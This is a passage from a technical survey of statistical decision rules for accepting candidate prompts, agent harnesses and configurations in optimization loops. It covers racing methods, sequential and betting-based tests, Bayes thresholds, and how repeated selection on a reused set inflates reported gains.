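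F-Race needs a complete list of candidates at the start. Its successor irace runs a series of races and generates new candidates between them. It starts with random configurations and runs them on a minimum number of items before the first statistical test. *Analyzing the Impact of Undersampling on the Benchmarking and Configuration* (2022) describes a setup in which each race continues until at most five "elite" configurations remain. irace then samples new configurations near the elites and races them against the elites. A race also ends early if the remaining budget is too small to run the survivors on another item, according to *Non-Elitist Selection Can Improve the Performance of Irace* (2022). The search as a whole has no test of whether further races are worthwhile and continues until the budget runs out.

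irace offers a t-test as an alternative to the Friedman test, and *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) mentions an optional correction for multiple comparisons. The package also added *elitist racing*, in which a newcomer can eliminate an elite only after running on at least as many items. This prevents a new configuration with a few lucky results from displacing one with a long record.

### Giving the incumbent more runs

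ParamILS and SMAC, two other tools for tuning software configurations, use a related idea without statistical tests. They start each challenger on a few items and give it more only while it scores at least as well as the incumbent. They also give the incumbent new runs during the search, which corrects lucky scores. If a prompt with a true accuracy of 70% scored 78% on its first 100 tickets, its average should fall to about 74% after another 100.

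In the FocusedILS version of ParamILS, a configuration beats another if it does at least as well on the same number of items, and promising configurations get extra runs. SMAC runs the incumbent on a new item before each challenge, up to a limit, then runs the challenger on some of the incumbent's items. If the challenger's average is worse, SMAC rejects it. Otherwise SMAC doubles the number of additional items and compares again. The challenger replaces the incumbent if it has run on all of the incumbent's items and its average was not worse at any check.

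Early checks save evaluations but also reject many good challengers. Suppose the ticket company compares a challenger with the incumbent after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 tickets, and rejects it whenever it is behind. A challenger that is 2 points worse uses 27 tickets on average instead of 64, and passes all seven checks 21% of the time. A challenger that is 4 points better passes them about 49% of the time, compared with about 80% for a single check at 64 tickets. The procedure suits searches in which challengers are easy to write and most are much worse than the incumbent. When good challengers are rare, it is safer to run more tickets before the first check.

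### How racing relates to best-arm identification

A Hoeffding race is nearly the same algorithm as successive elimination. The main difference is that a race tests candidates on a finite set of shared items instead of independent draws. A race can therefore use paired tests, but it can also run out of items with several candidates left. It naturally ends with a set of candidates that the data can't separate, whereas a best-arm algorithm has to return a single candidate.

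Many races also have weaker guarantees than fixed-confidence algorithms. In F-Race, a 5% significance level applies to each test separately, and the basic procedure does not limit the errors over all the tests.

Unlike sequential halving, a race eliminates a candidate only when the evidence is strong enough, so the number of evaluations it needs is harder to predict. It also evaluates all remaining candidates equally often, whereas LUCB concentrates on the leader and its closest rival. Several current optimizers combine these features.

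### Races in current optimizers

*CAPO* (Zehle, Schlager and colleagues, 2025) races prompts inside an evolutionary optimizer. The optimizer keeps ten prompts, and in each round a language model writes four more by merging and rephrasing existing ones. All 14 then race on blocks of 30 examples, up to 300 in total. A prompt drops out once at least ten others beat it in paired t-tests at a significance level of 20%. If more than ten prompts remain after all the blocks, the ten with the highest scores survive.

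A 20% significance level is very loose, and Zehle and colleagues chose not to correct it for multiple tests because that would delay eliminations. They argue that losing the best prompt is very unlikely, since several tests would have to be wrong at once. This protection is weakened because all the comparisons involving one prompt use the same outputs from that prompt, so one unlucky block can make it look worse than many others at once. If 14 prompts were equally good and the tests were one-sided, a given prompt would drop out after the first block about 4% of the time, compared with about one in 60,000 if the errors were independent.

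The race saved 44% of evaluations on average but didn't produce better prompts. Final accuracy with racing was 88.8% on news classification and 73.7% on school maths, compared with 89.2% and 75.0% without it. These differences are within the variation between three runs. Both versions had the same total budget, so the version with racing used the saved evaluations to try more prompts, which evidently didn't help. Racing did find fairly good prompts sooner, but a user would benefit from this only by stopping the search earlier.

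*MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) replaces the t-tests with a procedure modelled on SMAC. Its optimizer looks for prompts that are both accurate and cheap to run, so it keeps a set of incumbents with different trade-offs. A challenger runs on blocks that all the incumbents have already run on. The optimizer compares the challenger with the most similar incumbent after the first block, and again whenever the challenger's results improve. It stops evaluating the challenger if that incumbent is at least as good on both measures and better on one. After each challenge, the optimizer runs the incumbent with the fewest evaluations on another block.

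On average, a challenger needed about 90 examples instead of 300, and the optimizer tested up to 5.7 times as many prompts for the same number of tokens. In 8 of 12 settings, it found a better set of trade-offs than a version that always used all 300 examples. Büssing and colleagues treat that comparison as a test of the stopping procedure, since the procedure is the main difference between the two versions. But the two versions did not differ significantly on accuracy alone, and neither differed significantly from the original CAPO. The comparison rule has no error rate, so these experiments are the only evidence for it.

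*HERO* combines paired comparisons with an allocation rule similar to LUCB's. The optimizer first runs four challengers on the same 50 examples, then assigns two more blocks of 50. The first block goes to the leader. The second goes to the challenger with the highest upper estimate (its measured gain plus one standard error) if that estimate exceeds 1 percentage point, and otherwise to the leader. Each round takes 300 challenger evaluations instead of the 1,000 needed to run all four on the full set.

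On 50 tickets, the standard error would be 6.3 points, so a challenger that scored 5 points worse than the incumbent could still qualify for another block. The multiplier of one standard error and the 1-point margin are tuned settings, with no known error probability. At the end of the round, the challenger with the highest estimated gain wins, even if it ran on only the first 50 examples. A challenger that was lucky on those examples can therefore beat a rival whose score fell when it ran on more data. The standard error does account for examples that come from the same database or domain, which many optimizers ignore.

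After five rounds, a second race chooses the final prompt from an archive of the accepted prompts and others that cleared the margin. Its budget is 75% of what it would take to score all of them on the full selection set. On three of the four benchmarks, this race reuses the examples that were used to admit prompts to the archive, so a prompt could win just because it happens to suit those examples. With GPT-5, the optimizer had the highest average accuracy of those compared on all four benchmarks. The paper doesn't test the optimizer without its races, so their contribution is unknown.

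*Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents Successive Scale Racing, a method for optimizing an agent's harness, the software around it. A language model writes four new versions of the current harness, called children. Each is based on a different share of the records from past tasks, because existing optimizers often did worse when they used all the records. In the main tests, the children and their parent first run twice on a batch of up to 20 tasks. The two lowest-scoring children drop out, and the other two run on a second batch with the parent. The better child replaces the parent only if its total score is strictly higher than the parent's.

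The parent stays in the race until the final comparison, so it and the winning child have results on the same tasks. The final step is still greedy acceptance, on at most 40 tasks. Half of those tasks or slightly fewer come from the training set, including some whose records helped to produce the children, so a child can win by doing better on familiar tasks. The first cut is also risky, because with noise like that in the ticket example, it would eliminate a child that is truly 4 points better than the other three about 30% of the time.

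Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how much performance a round can lose through these mistakes, but the bound is very loose at this scale. With the settings used for two of the three benchmarks and an error probability of 5%, it guarantees only that the new harness is at most 41 points worse than its parent, even assuming that the training tasks introduce no bias. The optimizer doesn't use the bound to eliminate anything.

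The experimental results are better than that guarantee. In an audit with 12 harnesses and 160 tasks, racing cost 40% as much as a full evaluation and chose a harness that scored 65.3%, compared with 65.7% for the full evaluation's best harness. The complete optimizer also had the highest average score in all six main comparisons. It stops when its budget runs out or after two rounds without improvement (eight failed challengers).

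| Method | What eliminates a candidate | Status of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding race | A confidence interval entirely worse than the leader's | Guarantee for the whole race |
| F-Race and irace | A significant difference in a Friedman test or t-test | Error rate for one test only |
| SMAC | A worse average on shared items | No error rate |
| CAPO | Ten others significantly better at the 20% level | Tuned; no correction for repeated tests |
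| MO-CAPO | A similar incumbent that is at least as good on both measures | No error rate |
| HERO | A gain of 1 point or less, or a lower gain than a rival's | Tuned margin and multiplier |
| Successive Scale Racing | A fixed quota after the first batch | Quota set in advance; loose bound on the loss |

### Unrepresentative blocks and repeated tests

A race can eliminate the best candidate because of a bad first block. Suppose the ticket company dropped every prompt that trailed the leader by 0.84 standard errors, which corresponds to a one-sided level of 20%. After a first block of 30 tickets, it would have dropped the 74% prompt about 24% of the time. A first block of 100 tickets would reduce this to about 10%, and a threshold of 2.7 standard errors would reduce it to well under 1% even with 30 tickets. CAPO also uses a 20% level, but it is much less likely to lose the best prompt because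 it drops a prompt only when ten others are significantly better. This rule limits each race to four eliminations.

No threshold protects against blocks that aren't random. Suppose the best prompt beats a rival by 14 points on software tickets and trails it by 6 points on hardware tickets, and tickets are split evenly between the two types. The best prompt is 4 points better overall. If the file lists the hardware tickets first, the best prompt will look worse from the start, and after 400 tickets it has about an even chance of trailing by at least 2.7 standard errors. More data makes the wrong decision more likely until the software tickets arrive. Shuffling the items prevents this, and giving each block the same mix of ticket types is better still. In their experiments, Zehle and colleagues turn off block shuffling between races so that they can reuse stored scores. Every race in a run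 therefore starts with the same 30 examples, and a prompt that does badly on them is at a disadvantage each time.

A selection set can also be too uniform. According to *irace-evo* (2025), irace may find no meaningful differences between configurations if its training problems are too simple or too similar, and the configuration it chooses may then do poorly on harder problems. If a race eliminates no configurations, the test items may therefore be too easy.

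Repeated testing increases the risk of a wrong elimination. If the eight ticket prompts were equally good, a single check would have at most a 2.4% chance of finding a given prompt 2.7 standard errors behind at least one of the others. Checking after every 100 tickets up to 900 raises that limit to about 21%, unless the company uses a test designed for repeated looks. Losing one of several equal prompts does no harm, but the same errors can remove a prompt that is slightly better than the rest.

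An optimizer also runs many races, and the incumbent may have to survive all of them. If each race had a 5% chance of wrongly eliminating it, the chance of losing it this way at least once in 20 races would be 64%. Elitist racing and a protected parent reduce this risk by keeping the incumbent in the race until a challenger has been tested on as many items. The decision to replace it then depends on the final comparison between the two, which needs its own error control.

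## Testing one challenger against the incumbent

Replacing the incumbent requires a test that rarely accepts a worse challenger, usually accepts a better one, and stops as soon as the answer is clear.

### Looking after every ticket

An ordinary 5% significance test has a 5% false positive rate only if the user fixes the number of items in advance and tests once. Suppose a challenger is exactly as good as the ticket company's incumbent, so each discordant ticket is like a fair coin toss. If the company waits for 20 discordant tickets, the challenger needs at least 15 wins to reach significance, which happens 2% of the time. If the company instead tests after every ticket and accepts the challenger at the first significant result, five wins out of five are enough, as are seven out of eight, nine out of eleven or ten out of thirteen. These extra chances raise the probability of reaching significance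 within 20 discordant tickets to about 10%.

The false positive rate keeps rising as more tickets come in. After $n$ coin tosses, the difference between wins and losses is typically around $\sqrt{n}$. The difference needed for significance also grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so it can still arise by chance however large the sample gets, and every doubling of the data adds another opportunity for this to happen. According to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, the rate reaches 100% if there is no limit on the sample size. In the paper's simulations, it had more than doubled by 10,000 observations.

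*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measures the effect for language models. Six simulated models of equal quality answered 2,000 items, with 200 checks along the way at a nominal 5% level. Ordinary tests gave false positives in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test, compared with 1.6% for a test designed for repeated checks.

If the company wants to check the results only a few times, it can split the 5% between the checks, for example by testing four times at 1.25%. It needs a different kind of test if it wants to check an unlimited number of times.

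### McNemar's exact test

The test in the coin-toss example is McNemar's exact test, from 1947. It uses only the discordant items. If the challenger wins $w$ of them and loses $l$, the one-sided p-value is the probability that a fair coin would do at least as well:

$$p = \sum_{k=w}^{w+l} \binom{w+l}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{w+l}.$$

On 770 tickets, the company would expect about 154 discordant ones, and a challenger would need at least 88 wins to pass. A challenger with the 4-point improvement would win 92 on average and pass about 79% of the time, in line with the earlier sample-size calculation. On 100 tickets with 20 discordant ones, the same challenger would pass only 13% of the time. The exact test is stricter than the normal approximation here, because two equally good versions would produce 14 or more wins for the challenger 5.8% of the time, just above the 5% threshold.

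The test also reduces the number of labels needed. As *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) discusses, items on which both versions give the same output don't need labels, because they can't favor either version. The company would label only the tickets that the two prompts categorize differently. For the good challenger, that is between 154 and about 290 of the 770 tickets, depending on how often both prompts are wrong in different ways.

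*SAGE* (2026) uses a one-sided paired test of this kind to decide which edits to an agent's skills to accept, weighting losses more heavily than wins. It compares this with accepting any edit that raises the validation score, on five benchmarks with four models and equal budgets. The test led to the highest final score in all 20 settings, and on one mathematics benchmark the score rose from 34 to 49. However, the test reuses one validation set, so its nominal error rate isn't guaranteed.

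### Testing by betting

In *testing by betting*, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, at every discordant item, bets a fraction $b$ of the current wealth on the challenger at even odds. A win multiplies the wealth by $1+b$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-b$. The company can check after every ticket and accepts the challenger as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for an error rate of α = 5%.

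This works because nobody can expect to make money from a fair or unfavorable bet. Let $M_t$ be the wealth after t discordant items and p the probability that the challenger wins the next one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{t+1} \mid \text{past}] = M_t\,[p(1+b) + (1-p)(1-b)] = M_t\,[1 + b(2p-1)].$$

If the challenger is no better than the incumbent, p is at most 1/2 and the expected wealth never rises. A process with this property is called a *supermartingale*. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) explains that the expected value of a non-negative supermartingale when you stop is at most its starting value, even if you use the data to decide when to stop. Statisticians call a wealth process with this guarantee an *e-process*.

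Suppose the company stops when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, or when the tickets run out. The expected wealth at that moment, $\mathbb{E}[M_{\text{stop}}]$, is at most 1. It is also at least $1/\alpha$ times the probability of reaching $1/\alpha$, because wealth can't be negative in the other cases. Therefore

$$1 \ge \mathbb{E}[M_{\text{stop}}] \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\,P(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha), \quad\text{so}\quad P(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha.$$

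This is *Ville's inequality*, from 1939. If the gambler's wealth would average at most 1, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The argument still holds if b changes from item to item, but *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) specifies that each bet may use only past observations.

The size of the bet doesn't affect the guarantee, but it has a large effect on power. With b = 0.5, eight straight wins are enough, since $1.5^8 = 25.6$. However, one loss cancels about 1.7 wins. The typical growth of wealth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier,

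$$p\ln(1+b) + (1-p)\ln(1-b),$$

which for b = 0.5 is positive only if the challenger wins more than about 63% of discordant items. The better ticket prompt wins 12 out of every 20, or 60%. Its wealth would typically shrink by about 3% per discordant ticket, and even with unlimited tickets it would reach 20 less than half the time. (The arithmetic mean over many runs would still grow, because of a few runs with enormous wealth.)

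Wealth typically grows fastest with the bet $b = 2p-1$, which equals the true gain divided by the share of discordant items. For the 4-point improvement, this is 0.04/0.20 = 0.2. The logarithm of wealth then grows by an average of 0.020 per discordant ticket. Since $\ln 20 = 3.0$, wealth reaches 20 after about 150 discordant tickets, or 750 tickets in total.

| Bet (b) | Straight wins needed | Share of wins needed for growth | Discordant items needed at 60% wins | Discordant items needed at 80% wins |
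|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32 | 52.5% | 200 | 54 |
| 0.2 | 17 | 55% | 150 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 63% | Wealth typically shrinks | 16 |

A user who doesn't know the likely gain can adapt the bet to past results. Farzaneh and Simeone describe two such strategies. One estimates the best bet from the average result so far, and the other adjusts the bet after every result using a method from online learning.

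Being able to check the results at any time reduces the test's power somewhat. Within 770 tickets, the betting test with b = 0.2 would accept the better prompt about 64% of the time, compared with about 80% for a single test at the end. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds a similar loss of power on real leaderboards. Of nine comparisons between models with adjacent ranks, a test for continuous monitoring left five unresolved, while an ordinary test left four.

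In return, the company can pause the test and resume it later. If a challenger has a wealth of 8 when the tickets run out, the company can continue from 8 once new ones arrive. With an ordinary test, adding data because the result was almost significant would raise the false positive rate.

The test so far ends early only when it accepts, so bad challengers would use every available ticket. This is a serious problem when nine challengers in ten are bad. The company can fix it by also rejecting a challenger once its wealth falls to b = 0.2. Rejecting early can't increase false acceptances, so the 5% guarantee still holds. The result amounts to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s. The better prompt would pass about 83% of the time and use about 560 tickets on average. A prompt that is 2 points worse would pass about 0.2% of the time and use about 210. The average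 over all challengers is about 250 tickets, a third of what the fixed test uses for similar power.

### PACE

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses the betting test to control how language models rewrite their own prompts. The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models, mainly on school maths problems. In each round, a separate model proposed one edit, which was accepted or rejected based on a reused set of 40 problems. Another 120 problems were used only to check the decisions afterwards. The settings were b = 0.5 and α = 5%.

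In the first experiment, the initial prompt contained a planted instruction that severely harmed performance. The proposer could make a large improvement by removing it, but many other edits were useless. In the second experiment, no large improvement was available, and the models answered at a sampling temperature of 0.7, so their scores varied from run to run. The table shows averages over five runs of the first experiment and three of the second.

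| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Greedy: acceptances per run | Greedy: false acceptances | Greedy: change in accuracy | PACE: acceptances per run | PACE: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted improvement | 1.5 billion | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points | 1.0 | +57 points |
| Planted improvement | 3 billion | 3.0 | 30% | +54 points | 1.0 | +74 points |
| No improvement | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −5 points | 0.3 | 0 points |
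| No improvement | 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3 points | 0.3 | −1 point |
| No improvement | 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0 points | 0.0 | 0 points |

PACE found the planted improvement in every run and accepted nothing else. It also used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance (1,712 instead of 2,080 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model). The pattern was the same on a second arithmetic benchmark and a science quiz.

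The large difference in the number of acceptances is convincing, but the differences in accuracy are less so. The 20-point advantage with the largest model comes from five runs in which greedy acceptance had a standard deviation of 30 points, and ZayxShawn attributes it to noise between runs. The losses under greedy acceptance were clearest for the smallest model, and Hu and Tang saw such losses in their exploratory runs but not in their pre-registered ones. The false acceptance rates include harmless edits, because an accepted edit counted as false if accuracy on the 120 problems didn't rise. The 3-billion-parameter model could therefore have a rate of 100% and lose no accuracy.

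The experiments are stronger evidence for using a statistical test than for using one based on betting. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did exactly as well as PACE on the planted improvement, and also accepted less than one edit per run when there was no improvement to find.

The planted improvement was also far larger than most real ones. When ZayxShawn used a milder handicap, worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points. Greedy acceptance gained all 18, although 17% of the changes it accepted were false improvements. Under the same settings, the ticket company's 4-point improvement would pass only about 1.4% of the time, because only about eight of the 40 tickets would be discordant and the challenger would have to win practically all of them. Anyone who adopts PACE for small improvements should use a smaller bet and many more items.

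The guarantee applies to each challenger separately. If a search tests 100 challengers that are no better than the incumbent, the guarantee still allows up to five false acceptances on average. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, therefore classify PACE as giving only a per-decision guarantee. A guarantee for the whole run requires further measures. Even the per-decision guarantee assumes that the items were not used to choose the challenger. Hu and Tang point out that the guarantee becomes invalid if the search picks the best of several challengers before the test or reuses the items across rounds. ZayxShawn treats the effect of reuse as an empirical question that the theorem does not cover.

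### Noise floors and fixed margins

Some evaluations produce a single number per run instead of a pass or fail for each item, such as when an agent changes a training script, trains a model and measures its loss. These evaluations have no discordant items to count, but repeated runs can show how much the score varies by chance.

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, describe a team of agents that runs machine-learning experiments and tests challengers against a shared incumbent. All agents build on the incumbent, so a false acceptance affects all their later experiments. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score over repeated runs of the same code. The system accepts a challenger immediately if its measured gain is above 2σ. If the gain is positive but at most 2σ, the system runs the challenger again with a new random seed and accepts it only if both runs beat the incumbent.

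Each of these second runs also helps to estimate σ. After n such pairs with scores $x_i$ and $y_i$, the estimate is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)^2}.$$

The system uses a cautious default for σ until it has three pairs, then estimates σ from the pairs and fixes it after five so that later data can't change the standard. This requires no extra experiments, but an estimate from three to five pairs is typically off by 30% to 40%.

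The gate is looser than "two standard deviations" suggests, because the incumbent's score is noisy too. Suppose the challenger is exactly as good as the incumbent, and the incumbent's score comes from one ordinary run. The chance that two challenger runs both beat that score is one in three, since each of the three runs is equally likely to be the lowest. Large lucky gains on the first run add about one percentage point, so the gate would accept about 34% of equally good challengers, compared with 50% for greedy acceptance. Rerunning the incumbent too would make the gate considerably stricter.

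Fixed margins on pass-or-fail episodes can be similarly loose. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a new harness must pass at least three more validation episodes than the current one, without more unsafe episodes. A task's outcome differs between two identical runs about 26% of the time, so a harness with no real effect meets the three-episode margin about 28% of the time. The experimenters deliberately chose a permissive margin and base their conclusions only on held-out tasks. Using held-out tasks keeps the selection process from inflating the reported results, but the search can still build on a worse harness.

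The opposite problem appears in *ScienceClaw* (2026), where very few validation episodes may be relevant to a change. The system requires a minimum number of episodes to improve and limits how many can get worse. Suppose there are two relevant episodes, each with a 10% chance of improving by luck and a 10% chance of getting worse. A rule that accepts any net gain would accept a useless change 17% of the time, while a rule that requires both episodes to improve would accept it only 1% of the time. But the stricter rule would also accept a real improvement only 1.4% of the time if the probabilities were 12% and 8%, as for the better ticket prompt. With so few episodes, no rule can both reject useless changes and detect small improvements reliably.

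### Testing against a fixed target

A company may need a prompt that is good enough, whether or not it beats the incumbent by much. Zecchin, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Adaptive Learn-then-Test*, use betting for this purpose. The user sets a maximum error rate r, and every candidate has its own gambler, who bets that the candidate's error rate is below r. After each item, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

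$$1 + c\,(r - \text{loss}),$$

where the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and c sets the size of the bet. If the true error rate is r or higher, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so Ville's inequality applies as before.

The method can use the results so far to choose which candidate to run next. It usually picks the uncertified candidate with the highest wealth, and sometimes picks one at random. It stops when it has certified as many candidates as the user asked for, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. The older, non-adaptive version has to fix the whole testing schedule in advance and gives no answer until the end.

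Testing many candidates creates more chances for error, so the method needs a stricter standard than it does for one candidate. It can limit either the probability that the certified set contains any bad candidate or the expected share of bad candidates in that set. The simplest way to limit that probability is to divide the error rate among the candidates. With eight prompts and a total error rate of 5%, each prompt would need a wealth of 160 instead of 20.

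Zecchin and colleagues tested the method on prompts that one Llama model wrote for a smaller one, with a target error rate of at most 20%. Within 1,000 rounds, the method identified half of the prompts that met the target, while random selection identified less than 10%. These averages cover only tasks on which the method certified at least one prompt. The user could then pick the shortest certified prompt to save tokens.

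This lets a search stop at the first version that certifiably meets the target. Certifying a version that only just meets it can still take a lot of data. If the ticket company required an accuracy of 72%, a prompt with 74% would typically need about 3,000 tickets to reach a wealth of 20. With eight prompts and the stricter threshold, it would need about 5,000.

### The Bayes threshold

Significance tests and betting tests limit false acceptances, but neither accounts for how often the proposer improves on the incumbent. That frequency matters to a user who mainly wants the highest expected accuracy.

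Suppose the true gains of challengers follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance $s^2$. The measured gain m adds noise with variance $e^2$. The best estimate of a challenger's true gain is an average of μ and m, weighted by the precision of each:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid m] = \frac{\mu/s^2 + m/e^2}{1/s^2 + 1/e^2} = \frac{\mu e^2 + m s^2}{s^2 + e^2}.$$

Accepting the challenger raises expected accuracy if this estimate is above zero, which is the case when

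$$m > -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

Hu and Tang derive this rule for optimization loops. If most proposals are harmful, μ is negative and the threshold is positive, so a measured gain must be large enough to outweigh the prior expectation that the challenger is worse. The threshold is higher when the measurement is noisier, because m is less reliable, and when challengers differ little in quality, because a large measured gain is then more likely to be noise. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is right only if the average proposal has no effect.

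In the ticket example, μ is −1.4 points and $s^2$ is 3.2 squared points. On 100 tickets, $e^2$ is about 20, so the threshold is 8.6 points; on 770 tickets, it is 1.1 points. These figures are approximate because the true gains are either +4 or −2 points rather than normally distributed. Since a good challenger gains twice as much as a bad one loses, the company should accept a challenger whenever the odds that it is good are better than 1 to 2. The odds before the test are 1 to 9, so the data must be at least 4.5 times as likely under a good challenger as under a bad one. This gives thresholds of about 6 points on 100 tickets and 1.65 points on 770.

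If half of all challengers were good, the threshold on 100 tickets would fall to about −1.3 points, and the company should accept some challengers that scored slightly worse than the incumbent. Good challengers can be at least this common at the start of a real search. On a question-classification task, Hu and Tang found that 75% to 100% of the first rewrites of a one-sentence prompt improved it, but most later rewrites made it worse. A threshold calibrated on the first round would therefore be far too lenient later.

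The main practical difficulty is estimating μ and $s^2$. The company can estimate μ by averaging the measured gains of all challengers, including the rejected ones, and $s^2$ by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of those gains. But with 50 challengers on 100 tickets each, the standard error of the $s^2$ estimate would be nearly 5, larger than the true value of 3.2. The company would need more tickets per challenger or many more challengers. Hu and Tang took their values from a pilot in which every candidate was scored on a large separate set.

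### Expected change per round

The expected change in true accuracy combines both kinds of error in one number. In the ticket example, if a rule accepts a share G of the good challengers (4 points better) and a share B of the bad ones (2 points worse), the expected change per round is

$$0.1 \times 4G - 0.9 \times 2B \text{ points}.$$

A perfect rule would gain 0.4 points a round.

| Rule | Tickets per challenger | Good challengers accepted | Bad challengers accepted | Expected change per round |
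|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100 | 78% | 29% | −0.21 points |
| Bayes threshold of 6 points | 100 | 37% | 5% | +0.06 points |
| Greedy | 770 | 99% | 10% | +0.22 points |
| 5% test | 770 | 80% | 0.2% | +0.32 points |
| Bayes threshold of 1.65 points | 770 | 93% | 1% | +0.35 points |
| Betting, b = 0.2, limits of 20 and 0.2 | 250 on average | 83% | 0.2% | +0.33 points |

With 100 tickets, a better threshold turns a loss into a small gain, but only by rejecting most good challengers. With 770 tickets, even greedy acceptance makes progress, and the choice of threshold matters less. The 5% test accepts fewer good challengers than greedy acceptance but still does better, because bad challengers are nine times as common as good ones.

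The betting test comes close to the best result with a third of the tickets because it uses few of them on challengers that soon fall behind. However, its bet of 0.2 was chosen with knowledge of the true gain, and a company that guessed the gain wrong would save fewer tickets.

All these figures assume fresh tickets in every round, so 100 rounds would take about 25,000 tickets with the betting test and 77,000 with the fixed test. Most optimizers reuse one selection set instead, and in that setting the acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tested did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs.

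## How repeated selection inflates scores, and how to correct the reported gain

An optimizer that reuses one selection set keeps whichever prompt scores highest on it. A high score comes partly from quality and partly from luck, so the winner's score is too high on average. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. The *inflation* of a prompt is its score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy. A gain can also be too high, and its *overstatement* is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on held-out items.

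### The best of several equal prompts

Suppose eight ticket prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, any two of them disagree on 20% of tickets, and the company scores all eight on the same 100 tickets. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points. Part of that error is shared by all eight prompts, because the sample may contain unusually easy tickets, and doesn't affect which prompt scores highest. The rest differs from prompt to prompt and has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. The highest of eight independent normal draws is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring prompt will average about 74.5% on these tickets but only 70% on new ones.

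A search that tests challengers one at a time has the same problem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what greedy acceptance produces on a fixed selection set when no proposal is better than the starting version and the errors are independent. As with draws from an unchanging pool, the *i*th version scored is the best so far with probability 1/*i*, so N proposals lead to

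$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{N+1}$$

acceptances on average. That is 2.9 acceptances for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. After 99 proposals, the reported gain is 2.51 standard deviations, or about 8 points on the company's 100 tickets. After 1,000 it would be about 10 points.

Most of these acceptances come early, so the log would show quick progress followed by a plateau, as it would for a successful search that has run out of improvements. Chen and colleagues offer the calculation as a reference point, since errors in real loops are rarely independent. For example, if every version had exactly the same error, the loop would accept nothing.

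### The best of K challengers

Real challengers differ in quality, which makes the winner's score more trustworthy. Hu and Tang model a round in which the proposer writes K challengers and the optimizer picks the one with the largest measured gain. The true gains follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. Each measured gain also contains an error *c* that all K challengers share and an error of the challenger's own, with variance $e_{\text{own}}^2$. The expected overstatement is then

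$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured gain} - \text{true gain}] = (1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K + \mathbb{E}[c], \quad \sigma^2 = s^2 + e_{\text{own}}^2, \quad h^2 = \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, about 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16. σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains within a round, and $h^2$ is the share of their variance due to real differences in quality. If all challengers are equally good, $h^2$ is zero and the winner's lead is entirely due to luck.

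In the ticket example, $s^2$ is 3.2 squared points and the total noise variance on 100 tickets is about 20. Hu and Tang found that the challengers' own errors made up 44% to 60% of the noise variance, so the company might assume half, or 10 squared points. Only about a quarter of the winner's lead over the average challenger would then be real. A test on 100 tickets would overstate the winner's gain by 2.8 points with four challengers and by 4.9 points with sixteen. With four challengers on 770 tickets, the overstatement would be 0.6 points. On 100 tickets, the best of four would show an average gain of about 2.4 points but would actually be slightly worse than the incumbent.

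The shared error comes mostly from the incumbent. If the incumbent scores 3 points too low by chance, every challenger looks 3 points better. This doesn't change which challenger wins, so picking the best of K doesn't amplify the error, and on fresh tickets it averages zero. If all the noise were specific to individual challengers, the overstatement with four challengers would be 4.3 points rather than 2.8.

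The formula covers the best-scoring challenger before the optimizer decides whether to accept it. The overstatement is larger among accepted challengers because acceptance requires a positive measured gain. For example, if a single ticket challenger is actually 2 points worse but passes greedy acceptance on 100 fresh tickets, its measured gain averages about 3 points.

Hu and Tang checked the model after the fact on acceptances from the first round of their loops, before the selection set had been reused. With 16 items, the average overstatement was 9.1 points, and the model's estimate was 9.0. The agreement holds only on average; on one task the overstatement was 12.9 points, and the model's estimate was 7.0.

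### Lock-in

On a reused selection set, the incumbent keeps its lucky score, and every later challenger has to beat it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. Suppose luck that later challengers don't share raises a ticket prompt's score by 6 points, a typical amount for the best of 25 equally good prompts. A challenger that is 4 points better would then look 2 points worse. Greedy acceptance would take it about 20% of the time, compared with 78% on fresh tickets.

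This undermines survival rules. In the calculation by Chen and colleagues, the 50th equally good challenger has only a 2% chance of replacing the incumbent, but it would win 46% of the time if both prompts ran on fresh tickets. The search therefore looks finished when an incumbent with a lucky score on the selection set survives a long streak of challengers, even if it is no better than they are.

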